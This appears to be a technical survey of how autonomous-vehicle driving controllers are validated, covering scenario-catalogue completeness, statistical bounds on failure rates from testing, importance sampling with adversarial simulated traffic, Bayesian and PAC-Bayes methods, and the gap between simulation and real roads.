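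The calculation starts with the frequency of each known kind of scenario and adds one imaginary unknown kind with probability *p*, scaling down the known frequencies so that the total stays at 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every kind has come up, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The required amount of data is the number of draws sufficient in 95% of the repetitions.

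For *p* = 0.001 and a catalogue of 15 fairly common kinds, developers need to record about 3,000 scenarios. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number, because the chance that 3,000 scenarios include none of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a kind that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, they need about 30,000. If developers have recorded more than the required number and found no new kinds, Hauer and colleagues consider the catalogue complete for that value of *p*.

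A scenario list described as "complete" may still omit rare kinds of scenario. If developers have checked only for kinds that occur at least once in 1,000 left turns, a fleet that makes 20,000 left turns a day could still meet an unlisted kind up to 20 times a day.

The argument also works only if a new kind of scenario could have shown up in the data. Hauer and colleagues mention a dataset whose creators defined six kinds by hand and assigned every recording to one of them, so a seventh could not appear. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used has the same weakness because it puts each recording into the nearest existing category. A fairer check would settle the catalogue first, then record new traffic and allow recordings to be classified as "none of these".

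Roßberg and colleagues applied the coupon-collector method to their three catalogues, again with *p* = 0.001 and 95% confidence:

| Categories | Recordings needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The 9,841 recordings would be ample for the first catalogue but far too few for the other two, although all three describe the same traffic. The jump probably comes from categories with a single example. If a category makes up one recording in 9,841, it takes about 29,500 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. The frequencies also differ from those on a real motorway, because the researchers balanced the data to contain roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and stretches without a lane change.

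Good–Turing estimation takes a more direct route. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls: after drawing a sample, how likely is it that the next ball has a new colour? If *n* is the number of draws and *f*₁ the number of colours that appeared exactly once, the estimate is

probability that the next one is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

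Suppose developers record 1,000 crossings of a junction and 12 kinds of scenario appear exactly once. About 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of future crossings should then be of a kind not yet recorded. This estimate comes from comparing each recorded crossing with the other 999. Exactly 12 of the 1,000 are of a kind that does not appear among the others.

The estimate gives the share of crossings that are of unseen kinds, but the number of those kinds could be dozens or thousands. The estimate is also rough, because another 1,000 crossings from the same junction could easily contain 6 or 18 kinds that appear once, which would change the result to 0.6% or 1.8%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a general bound under which, with 95% confidence, the unseen share for a sample of this size exceeds its average by at most about 5.5 percentage points. That bound has to hold for every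 possible distribution, so the typical error is much smaller.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of scenario. If the catalogue has only one entry, "left turn", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If it distinguishes every type of vehicle, weather and walking direction, perhaps 200 kinds appear once and the estimate is 20%.

An estimate of what is missing from a dataset is meaningless without the list of categories it refers to. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided the same 1,533 recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 categories, and the share in thinly populated categories rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the recordings were in categories with fewer than five examples.

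Good–Turing also assumes that the crossings are independent draws from traffic that stays the same. Suppose a broken-down bus blocks a lane and the developers record three cars turning around it. That kind of crossing no longer counts as appearing once, although a single bus caused all three examples, so the estimate is too low. Recording at many junctions and on many days reduces this problem.

Changes in traffic are harder to deal with. If the developers recorded all 1,000 crossings in June, the 1.2% estimate applies to similar days, but not to the first snow, a new tram line or a sudden rise in electric scooter use. The estimate can't detect such changes because it uses only the old recordings. Pal and colleagues recommend using their coverage estimate before deployment and monitoring separately for changes afterwards.

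### Deciding when to stop

The industry has no generally accepted rule for when to stop adding scenarios. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026. The practitioners described continually adding scenarios from road data, expert knowledge and automatic generation, but reported no established method for determining when coverage is sufficient.

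Testers combine several criteria to decide when they have tested enough. Some compare the results with requirements set before testing, and some look at coverage figures or continue until additional mileage reveals nothing unexpected. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the stopping point is unclear, and two said that time and resources limit how much they test. One warned that automatically generated critical scenarios can be unrealistic. A developer could therefore raise a coverage score by adding situations that no driver will encounter.

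Nine interviews can't represent a whole industry, and seven of the nine people were existing contacts of the researchers. Some company may have a better method that it doesn't discuss. Still, the interviewees came from different countries and mostly worked at large companies. If a standard method existed, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

### Full coverage and remaining risk

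Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that learned driving systems have no meaningful coverage criteria. In conventional software, testers can measure which statements and branches of the program have run. This doesn't prove the program correct, but it gives them a systematic way to choose tests. Recording which parts of a neural network have been active is no substitute, because nobody knows how that activity relates to dangerous traffic situations.

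Sifakis also argues that success in the hardest scenarios does not guarantee success in easier ones, and experiments with AI driving systems have confirmed this. PlanT 2.0's failure at roadworks after testers removed the traffic cones is consistent with this finding. One successful test in a cell of the grid may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the cell.

Tests with full coverage can miss a dangerous failure rate. For example, a controller might fail in 2% of the scenarios in each of 25 left-turn cells. Testing one random scenario per cell gives 100% coverage, but the controller has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of passing every test. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each cell occurs in traffic, which testers need to know to estimate the failure rate.

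Coverage therefore fails as a measure of safety, though its defenders can fairly reply that it is still useful for finding gaps and directing tests. Hüger's study appears to support this strongly. Hüger selected 200 of 1,000 street images, either at random or by a risk score based on the six conditions. A missed pedestrian appeared together with at least one of the conditions in 34.0% of the images selected at random and 98.5% of those selected by risk score.

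However, most of that increase comes from how the study counts failures. An image could count as a failure only if it had at least one of the six conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 images had none, so the random selection was bound to score low. The detector was also very poor. It missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random selection and 87.3% in the risk-based one, so the supposedly harder images were slightly easier per pedestrian.

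The plain counts in the same study are a better argument for measuring coverage. Only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night and three as glare, and no method of selecting images could make up for that. Hüger recommends publishing results for such conditions with a clear statement that the evidence is thin. For the left turn, a developer might report no collisions in 400 daytime tests with oncoming traffic and pedestrians, and none in three such tests at night. The night result is almost worthless as evidence of safety, but the developer can see from the count that more night tests are needed.

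## Estimating the failure rate from scenario tests

A controller that crashes in half of all night-time left turns still has a one-in-eight chance of completing three of them without a collision, so three collision-free night tests rule out very little. The 400 collision-free daytime tests rule out much more. A short calculation shows how much, but it assumes that the scenarios are independent random draws from real traffic, which test scenarios hardly ever are.

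### What the rate measures

Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario, *θ*, by adding up the scenarios in which the controller fails, each weighted by how often it occurs:

*θ* = sum of *Op*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) over all concrete scenarios *x*

*Op*(*x*) is the operational profile, the share of real traffic that scenario *x* makes up. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the controller fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. With continuous parameters such as speed, the sum becomes an integral. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or a moment when a human has to take over, as long as the testers choose one definition before they start counting. They can also count failures per trip or per mile, but comparing a rate per left turn with a rate per mile requires knowing the number of left turns per mile.

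The profile depends partly on the controller. Liu and colleagues distinguish between reacting well to a hazard and avoiding hazardous situations, for example by not lingering in another car's blind spot. A car that creeps far into the junction will meet more oncoming drivers who swerve or brake than a car that waits further back. A profile taken from recordings of human drivers therefore only approximates the profile for a controller that drives differently.

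### A thousand turns without a collision

A tester draws 1,000 left turns independently from the profile, and the controller completes them all without a collision. If its true failure rate is *θ*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *θ*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*θ* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Any higher rate would have made a clean result even less likely than 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* clean tests, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so the 400 daytime tests give a bound of 0.75%. One collision in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the developers then repair the controller, the tester must restart the count from zero.

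As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3% means that a controller with a higher rate would get through the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability also requires some belief about the controller from before the test.

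Some tests base their confidence level on an assumption about similar cases instead of on random sampling. In the Michigan tests, Autoware passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, although it failed a separate test with people crossing elsewhere. If the 50 cases had been drawn at random from real traffic, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8%. Liu and colleagues instead assume that a controller that passes one case would also pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for more dangerous cases. In their worked example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so 50 well-spaced cases can certify a range of walking speeds and distances. Assuming that similar cases have the same result is reasonable for a controller whose behaviour changes smoothly, but a learned controller can fail in a narrow set of conditions between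 two cases it passes, and the certificate would not account for that.

### How many crossings would match human drivers?

The State of Oregon's *Analysis Procedures Manual Version 2* (2025) gives an average of 0.477 crashes per million vehicles entering an urban four-way junction with traffic lights. The figure is rather old, as it is based on crashes at 106 junctions in 2003–2007. *Intersection Safety Screening*, from Anoka County, Minnesota, gives a statewide average of 0.548 for less busy junctions with traffic lights in 2018–2022, so the order of magnitude seems to be unchanged.

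To bring the zero-failure bound down to Oregon's average crash rate, a controller must complete 3/0.000000477, or about 6.3 million, crossings without a crash. The bound from 1,000 tests without a crash is about 6,300 times the Oregon rate.

The comparison is rough. Most crashes involve two vehicles, so a single driver's chance of being in one is nearly twice the quoted rate, which would roughly halve the number of crossings. The rate also averages over all traffic at the junction, including cars going straight ahead, and a left turn across oncoming traffic is probably more dangerous than the average crossing. Oregon counts only reported crashes, which leaves out many below the $2,500 reporting threshold, so a test that treats any contact as a failure is stricter.

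None of these corrections changes the conclusion that a thousand tests are far too few. Severe crashes would take even more testing to rule out. Minnesota averages about 1 fatal or serious-injury crash per 100 million vehicles entering the same type of junction, so showing that a controller does no worse would take some 290 million crossings without such a crash.

To pass such a test, a controller also has to be much better than the average human driver. One that matched the Oregon rate would average three crashes in 6.3 million crossings, so it would fail 95% of the time. One with a tenth of that rate would pass about three times out of four.

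Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, made the corresponding argument about mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic has roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing parity takes about 300 million miles without a death. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the requirement as hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Crashes of any severity are much more frequent. At the Michigan average of three per million miles, which Liu and colleagues use, a million miles without a crash would be enough to show parity.

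Waymo's fleet has since passed 200 million driverless miles, so distances on this scale are now achievable. But a company can collect those miles only after deploying the cars, and its software changes along the way. The argument still holds for anyone who wants the evidence before deployment.

Simulation removes the need to drive long distances. Simulating 6.3 million left turns at half a minute each takes six years of driving time, which a thousand copies of the simulator running in parallel could finish in a little over two days. But even if the simulator were a perfect copy of the road, the tester would still need 6.3 million independent scenarios.

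### Scenarios that share a junction

Scenarios at one junction share its blind spots, so they count for less than the same number at different junctions. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the size of this effect. With *m* scenarios per junction and a correlation *ρ* between results at the same junction, *n* scenarios count roughly as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. A *ρ* of 0 means that the junction makes no difference, and a *ρ* of 1 means that the controller either passes or fails everything at a given junction. For 1,000 scenarios from 50 junctions and a *ρ* of 0.2, the formula gives 1,000/4.8, or 208. The following bounds all assume that *ρ* is 0.2 and that there were no collisions:

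| Scenarios | Junctions | Roughly equivalent to | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 480 | 24 | 100 | 3.0% |

The third row shows the problem with trying to reach 6.3 million by running the simulator for longer. A thousand times as many runs at the same 50 junctions barely improve the bound, because the tester has still seen only 50 junctions. The last row is the left-turn plan's test of familiar behaviour at new junctions. Repeating each of its scenarios three times would add even less, since the repeats differ only by chance variation in the software and the test rig.

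The penalty applies only if the claim is about junctions in general. An operator whose cars will use only those 50 junctions has tested all of them, so the estimate then depends on how well the scenarios represent the traffic there.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Testers can't estimate how strongly failures cluster from a test without failures, so they would have to use more frequent events, such as near misses. The formula is also only approximate when failures are very rare.

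*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests as a sequence in which a failure can change the chance of failure on the next run. The model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If that probability is one half, 1,000 clean runs give only about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. The model fits a long simulated drive better than a set of separate junctions, because a car that has misjudged its position may fail several times in a row.

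### Common classes and rare ones

Testers usually divide traffic into classes, test each class separately and then have to combine the results. Zhao and colleagues give the correct way to do this, which is to weight each class's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

*θ* = *Op*₁*θ*₁ + *Op*₂*θ*₂ + … + *Op*ₙ*θ*ₙ

With invented numbers for the left turn:

| Class | Share of turns | Failure rate in the class | Contribution to the total |
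|---|---|---|---|
| Routine turn | 98% | 0.00001 | 0.0000098 |
| Tight gap while someone is crossing | 1.9% | 0.001 | 0.000019 |
| Pedestrian turns back as an oncoming driver speeds up | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

The total failure rate is about 0.023%, or one failure in 4,400 turns, and the rarest class accounts for about 87% of it. The unweighted average of the three failure rates is 6.7%, nearly 300 times too high.

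The total failure rate depends heavily on how often the rare class occurs. If its true share is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the total nearly doubles, whereas doubling the failure rate for routine turns raises the total by only 4%. The rare class's share is also the hardest to measure. In 1,000 recorded turns, a developer would expect to see the rare class once, and one sighting gives a 95% confidence interval for its true share of 0.0025% to 0.56%. Even if the developer knew the failure rate for each of the three classes exactly, the total could then be anything from about 0.00003 to 0.0011.

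The frequencies also change. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and point out that estimating the profile and keeping it current is still an open problem for autonomous vehicles.

Routine driving also needs many tests, because routine turns make up nearly all the traffic and even a low failure rate there can produce many failures. If the controller passes 1,000 independent tests in the rarest class, the upper bound on its failure rate there is 0.3%. That class makes up 0.1% of turns, so under this bound it contributes at most three failures per million turns. The same result in the routine class would still be consistent with almost 3,000 failures per million. Testers who know how rare the rare events are can therefore rule out a large contribution from them with far fewer tests than routine driving requires.

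Ordinary driving may also contribute substantially to the failure rate. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That doesn't give a failure rate, because most driving happens under such conditions, but it is a good reason to include ordinary scenarios in the tests.

### Searching for failures

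If a controller fails once in 4,400 turns, random tests are a slow way to find out why. Testers can instead use an optimisation program to search for failures. The program runs a few scenarios, scores each by how close the car came to a collision, changes the speeds and gaps in the most dangerous ones, and runs those again. After a few rounds, most of the scenarios are dangerous.

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) applied a search of this kind to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using logical scenarios built from reconstructions of real crashes in China. The search found 96.83% of the crash scenarios and 92.07% of the near-crash scenarios, substantially more than random testing or a genetic algorithm, a common alternative. Those percentages measure how much of the dangerous part of the chosen scenarios the search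 found, not how often Apollo would crash.

A long list of failures isn't necessarily very useful either. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of those faults would improve reliability less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

### Correcting for the extra danger

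Importance sampling combines the efficiency of dangerous tests with an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution *q* that contains far more danger than real traffic, *p*, and gives each failure a weight that reverses the exaggeration:

*θ* ≈ (1/*n*) × sum of *F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the *n* tests

In the example with three classes, a tester might take half of 1,000 tests from the rarest class, which makes up 0.1% of real turns. Each failure in that class then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the controller fails 20% of the tests in that class, about 100 of the 500 tests fail, and they add 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002 to the estimate. This matches the class's share of real turns times its failure rate, 0.001 × 0.2. A tester drawing at random from real traffic would need half a million tests to get about 100 failures from this class.

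For a longer drive, the weight is the product of such ratios over all time steps. If an oncoming driver speeds up in 1 of 10,000 cases on the road and 1 of 10 in the test, that manoeuvre multiplies the weight by 1/1,000.

Choosing *q* is difficult when dozens of vehicles can each do something dangerous at any moment. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to make that choice. Nearly all vehicles drive normally, but at selected moments one cuts in or brakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. Their "dense" version deletes the uneventful moments and joins the rest together. In one experiment it discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes that the ordinary version never caused.

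The savings were large. All the figures below are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated copy of a German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
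| Real car on an urban test track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the short highway, the tested car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 runs with the trained traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rate estimates agreed within the precision of the test. The speed-ups don't include the effort of training the traffic.

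Several of the same researchers took part in the Michigan tests of October 2026, in which Autoware had an estimated three crashes per thousand miles. Liu and colleagues scored every possible manoeuvre by multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. At each critical moment, the vehicle with the highest total score became the adversary, while the others continued to drive normally. The tests also revealed faults that nobody had listed beforehand. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed.

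The weights are correct only if *p* is correct. The researchers adjusted the rates of human error in their simulated traffic until it had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They also checked the mix of crash types. But the overall crash rate can be right even when the frequencies of individual manoeuvres are wrong, and the weights depend on those frequencies.

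### Failures that the sampling misses

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if *q* is above zero wherever a failure could occur in real traffic. The estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the tester never samples, and running more tests from the same *q* doesn't fix this.

Sampling it very rarely is almost as bad. In the example, the rare class could consist of two equally common situations, the pedestrian who turns back and a motorcycle hidden behind an opposing car, each making up 0.05% of turns with a failure rate of 0.2. Together they contribute 0.0002. The tester has thought mainly of the pedestrian, so the motorcycle appears in only one test in 100,000. A campaign of 10,000 tests has about a 2% chance of including a collision with the motorcycle. In the other 98% of campaigns, the estimate for this class would be about half the true rate, with a reassuringly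 small margin of error. In the 2% that include a collision, a single failure with a weight of 50 would push the estimate to about 25 times the true rate, and the tester would probably suspect a mistake.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore recommends a mixture of sampling distributions that covers every cluster of dangerous scenarios, whereas some earlier methods concentrated on one. Finding all the clusters is the same problem as completing a scenario catalogue, so this advice helps most when the dangerous situations are already known. Testers can also reserve a tenth of the tests for ordinary traffic, which limits every weight to at most ten and prevents wild overestimates. With a thousand ordinary turns per campaign, however, the motorcycle would still appear in those turns only about once every two campaigns.

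Feng and colleagues themselves got an underestimate from one variant of their method, in which the traffic learned from the situations it was currently producing. The traffic caused more and more crashes during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed, more varied style of driving. They could recognise the error because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid running that many tests would have no such result to compare with.

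The method used by Liu and colleagues has a related weakness. It estimates how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested software. If a learned controller crashes in situations that people handle easily, such as a strangely painted van waiting at the light, few tests will cover those situations. Liu and colleagues limit this error by keeping some ordinary behaviour in the adversary's choices. The estimate is then correct on average, but a particular set of tests may still miss the failure.

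### Scenario catalogues against miles

Zhao and colleagues used a simple model to compare testing selected scenarios with driving miles and waiting for something to happen. They found that neither approach is always more efficient, although developers often say that scenario testing is.

Their model treats miles as random draws from the operational profile. The controller has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction *q* of real scenarios (not the sampling distribution above). A test that hits the fault leads to a perfect repair. After *t* random tests, the expected failure rate is

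*q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ

because the fault survives only if every test misses it. A catalogue divides the same number of tests among classes of scenario. If each test has the same chance *d* of revealing the fault, the expected rate is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ, so the catalogue is better exactly when *d* is larger than *q*. A catalogue that merely looks demanding may not meet that condition.

The more interesting case is a fault confined to one class. Take a catalogue of 100 classes with 100 tests each, compared with 10,000 random tests. Within its class, the fault causes a failure 1% of the time:

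| | Fault in a rare class (0.01% of traffic) | Fault in a common class (20% of traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before testing | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| Chance that random tests find it | 1% | nearly 100% |
| Chance that the catalogue finds it | 63% | 63% |
| Expected rate after random tests | 0.00000099 | practically 0 |
| Expected rate after the catalogue | 0.00000037 | 0.00073 |

The catalogue does better when the faulty class makes up much less than an equal share of traffic (here 1%), and random tests do better when it makes up much more. In this example, the fault that random tests find is 2,000 times more frequent on the road than the one the catalogue finds. The model counts all failures equally, however, so a rare fault may still deserve priority if it kills someone whenever it occurs.

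The model is deliberately simple, and real repairs sometimes introduce new faults, but it still supports using both methods. Random tests estimate the failure rate directly and find the common faults, while the catalogue finds faults that random testing would probably miss. Catalogue results can also contribute to the estimated rate, but only with the class weights and some account of how the testers chose scenarios within each class.

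### Using what developers already believe

The zero-failure bound is the same for a controller from an experienced team as for one from a student project. Bayesian inference can account for such differences. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when a test has few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

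Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001 and isn't willing to say more. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

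If the claim is a failure rate below 0.3%, the most pessimistic prior can be worked out by hand. It puts the 80% right at 0.1%, the worst rate that the assessor's belief allows, and the other 20% just above 0.3%, where a bad controller is most likely to pass. After *n* clean, independent tests, the confidence in the claim is

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.997ⁿ)

It reaches 95% after about 780 tests. Other starting beliefs give quite different numbers:

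| Belief before testing | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 0.3% |
|---|---|
| 90% sure that the rate is below 0.01% | 260 |
| 80% sure that it is below 0.1% | 780 |
| 50% sure that it is below 0.1% | 1,470 |
| Ordinary zero-failure bound, no prior | 1,000 |

The third assessor needs more tests than someone who uses no prior. The comparison isn't exact, because the Bayesian figure is a probability that the claim is true and the ordinary one isn't, but the Bayesian method clearly doesn't reduce the number of tests for every assessor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could bring the required testing of an autonomous vehicle down to a feasible amount if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high.

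Even an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the controller has less than a tenth of the Oregon crash rate needs about 1.7 million crossings without a crash to be 95% sure of human parity, meaning a crash rate below Oregon's.

The early versions of the method were for systems such as nuclear reactor protection, where any failure is serious and assessors expect to see none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to tests that include failures, as road testing on any scale will. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how an operator can also use the method to deploy in stages. The operator starts with a few cars and needs only enough evidence to support a short period of safe operation. If that period passes without a failure, it supports a longer one or a larger fleet. Deploying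 in stages limits the harm from an overconfident prior.

The method gives the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the assessor's belief would produce, so the result is unfounded if the belief is. For a learned controller, the assessor might base that belief on the record of an earlier version, but retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Zhao and colleagues regard finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles as an unsolved problem that depends on the case.

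### Guarantees from the training scenarios

PAC-Bayes theory offers a bound that doesn't need a separate test set. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the theory to robots that have to work in environments they have not encountered before. Their robot learns from *N* example environments, and the bound limits its average cost in new ones. If a failure costs 1 and a success 0, the average cost is simply the failure rate. The usual form is

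cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √((*KL* + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

The bound applies to a controller that picks its network weights at random from a learned distribution. *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and one that the developers fixed before training. The divergence is larger the more training changed the controller to fit the examples, so this term penalises possible memorisation. *δ* is the chance that the training environments were so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.

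For 1,000 training environments, no failures, a *KL* of 10 and a *δ* of 5%, the bound is 9.3%. A tighter form of the same theorem gives about 1.7%. Both are much weaker than the 0.3% from 1,000 held-out tests without a failure, because the controller has already trained on these environments. But developers can train on all their data and minimise the bound directly, as Majumdar and colleagues did. They tried the method on simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a small drone that flew through different arrangements of obstacles. A neural network for city driving has far more weights, and if its *KL* runs into the thousands, the bound from 1,000 environments exceeds 100% and is useless.

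Even a good PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average failure rate. A controller with a failure rate of 1% across all junctions might fail every time at one junction in a hundred.

It also requires the training environments and the future ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. The simple forms of the zero-failure bound and conservative Bayesian inference depend on the same condition. Importance sampling allows the test scenarios to have a different distribution from future traffic, but only if the tester knows the distribution of future traffic well enough to calculate the weights. In the example with three classes, if the rarest one grows from 0.1% to 0.3% of turns after a new school opens beside the junction, the failure rate rises from 0.00023 to 0.00063, although the controller hasn't changed.

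The condition is especially hard to meet for a new city. Thousands of junctions from four cities are a large sample of the junctions in those cities, but they give no bound on the failure rate in a fifth. If a developer had picked the four cities at random from all those where the cars might drive, the results would support a bound, but with a sample size of only four. If the controller failed in none of the four, the 95% upper bound on the share of cities where it fails would be 53%.

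## Whether simulation results hold on the road

If every simulated oncoming driver brakes to let the turning car through, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and simulating more turns won't correct it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead testers. It creates false confidence when a controller passes in simulation but would fail on the road, which can put a dangerous car into traffic. It creates a false alarm when the failure occurs only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time.

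### What a simulator must reproduce

A simulator of a busy intersection has to reproduce what the car's sensors pick up, how the car moves, and how other road users respond to it.

To simulate sensors, developers can turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional model of the street and render new camera and lidar data from wherever the simulated car goes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, built such a testbed and checked its images with the object detector in UniAD, a driving model. The detector scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images rendered from the same positions, and 0.242 on images rendered from three metres to the side. Most of the drop therefore came from the rendering itself rather than from leaving the recorded path.

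The testbed marks each moment as trusted if the car is close enough to the recorded path and direction. In tests of four driving models, 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened at trusted moments. Poor images may have contributed to the rest. The standard for the trust limit is rendered images on the recorded path, so the limit doesn't account for the larger loss between real and rendered images. The testbed also doesn't model traffic lights or weather yet, which is a serious gap for a signalised junction.

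Tests such as nuPlan's give the controller a ready-made list of road users, so they avoid the sensor problem but can't show whether the car would detect a pedestrian.

Errors in the car's motion can be just as important. Suppose a turning car must travel 20 metres from a standstill to clear the oncoming lane, and the simulated car does this in 4 seconds by accelerating at 2.5 m/s². If the real car is full of passengers and manages only 2 m/s², it takes about 4.5 seconds, and an oncoming car at 30 mph comes about 6 metres closer in the extra time. This makes no difference with a ten-second gap, but with a tight one, a turn that succeeded in simulation can end in a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about fidelity in general, noting that a more realistic image may change nothing, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can change the result.

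### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

The simplest simulated road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the controller does. If the controller waits two seconds longer than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into the controlled vehicle.

Rule-based traffic reacts. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration to

*a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

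Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the driver's desired speed, *s* the gap to whatever is ahead, and *s*\* the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. The formula covers only accelerating and braking within a lane, so it leaves out an oncoming driver who steers around the turning car's bumper or flashes the headlights to let it turn.

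In nuPlan, only the vehicles follow this rule. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, its designers left pedestrians and cyclists unreactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. So even in the "reactive" version, a pedestrian on the crosswalk never hesitates in response to a car creeping forward.

Li and colleagues do simulate that response. Their pedestrians decide from moment to moment whether to step off the kerb, with a probability that depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether it is yielding, how long they have waited and a few other factors. The researchers estimated most of these effects from recorded crossings, but they had too few recordings of yielding cars, so they assumed the size of the yielding effect.

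The third option is to train a network on recorded traffic and let it move the other road users. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses one such model, SMART, alongside replayed and rule-based traffic. SMART selects each vehicle's next move from a fixed set of short movements, much as a language model selects the next word.

The choice of traffic strongly affects the results. When Li and colleagues ran 656 episodes first with replayed vehicles and then with reactive ones, collisions that weren't the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and few followed hard braking. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, they replaced their reactive traffic with a few rule-based vehicles, and about half the episodes switched between having a collision and not having one. When they repeated the runs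 without changing the traffic, 5–10% switched. The replacement also thinned out the traffic, so driver behaviour can't account for all the difference.

Canevaro and colleagues also ran their scenarios from Germany and San Francisco with rule-based vehicles in place of the replayed ones:

| | Score, replayed traffic | Score, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 72.57 | 70.27 |
| PDM-Closed | 48.07 | 49.95 |
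| Diffusion Planner | 37.49 | 49.39 |
| PLUTO | 36.74 | 63.03 |
| PlanTF | 34.00 | 49.44 |
| Recorded human driver | 90.71 | 71.63 |

PLUTO, an imitation-based planner with a layer of hand-written rules, moved from fourth place among the five planners to second when rule-based cars replaced the recorded drivers. It still caused a collision in about 11% of scenarios, but it covered 61% of the human driver's distance instead of 39%. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the rule-based cars leave it more room. On the usual nuPlan test, PLUTO scored between 92 and 93 with either kind of traffic, so a developer who compared them only on that test would have concluded that the choice hardly matters.

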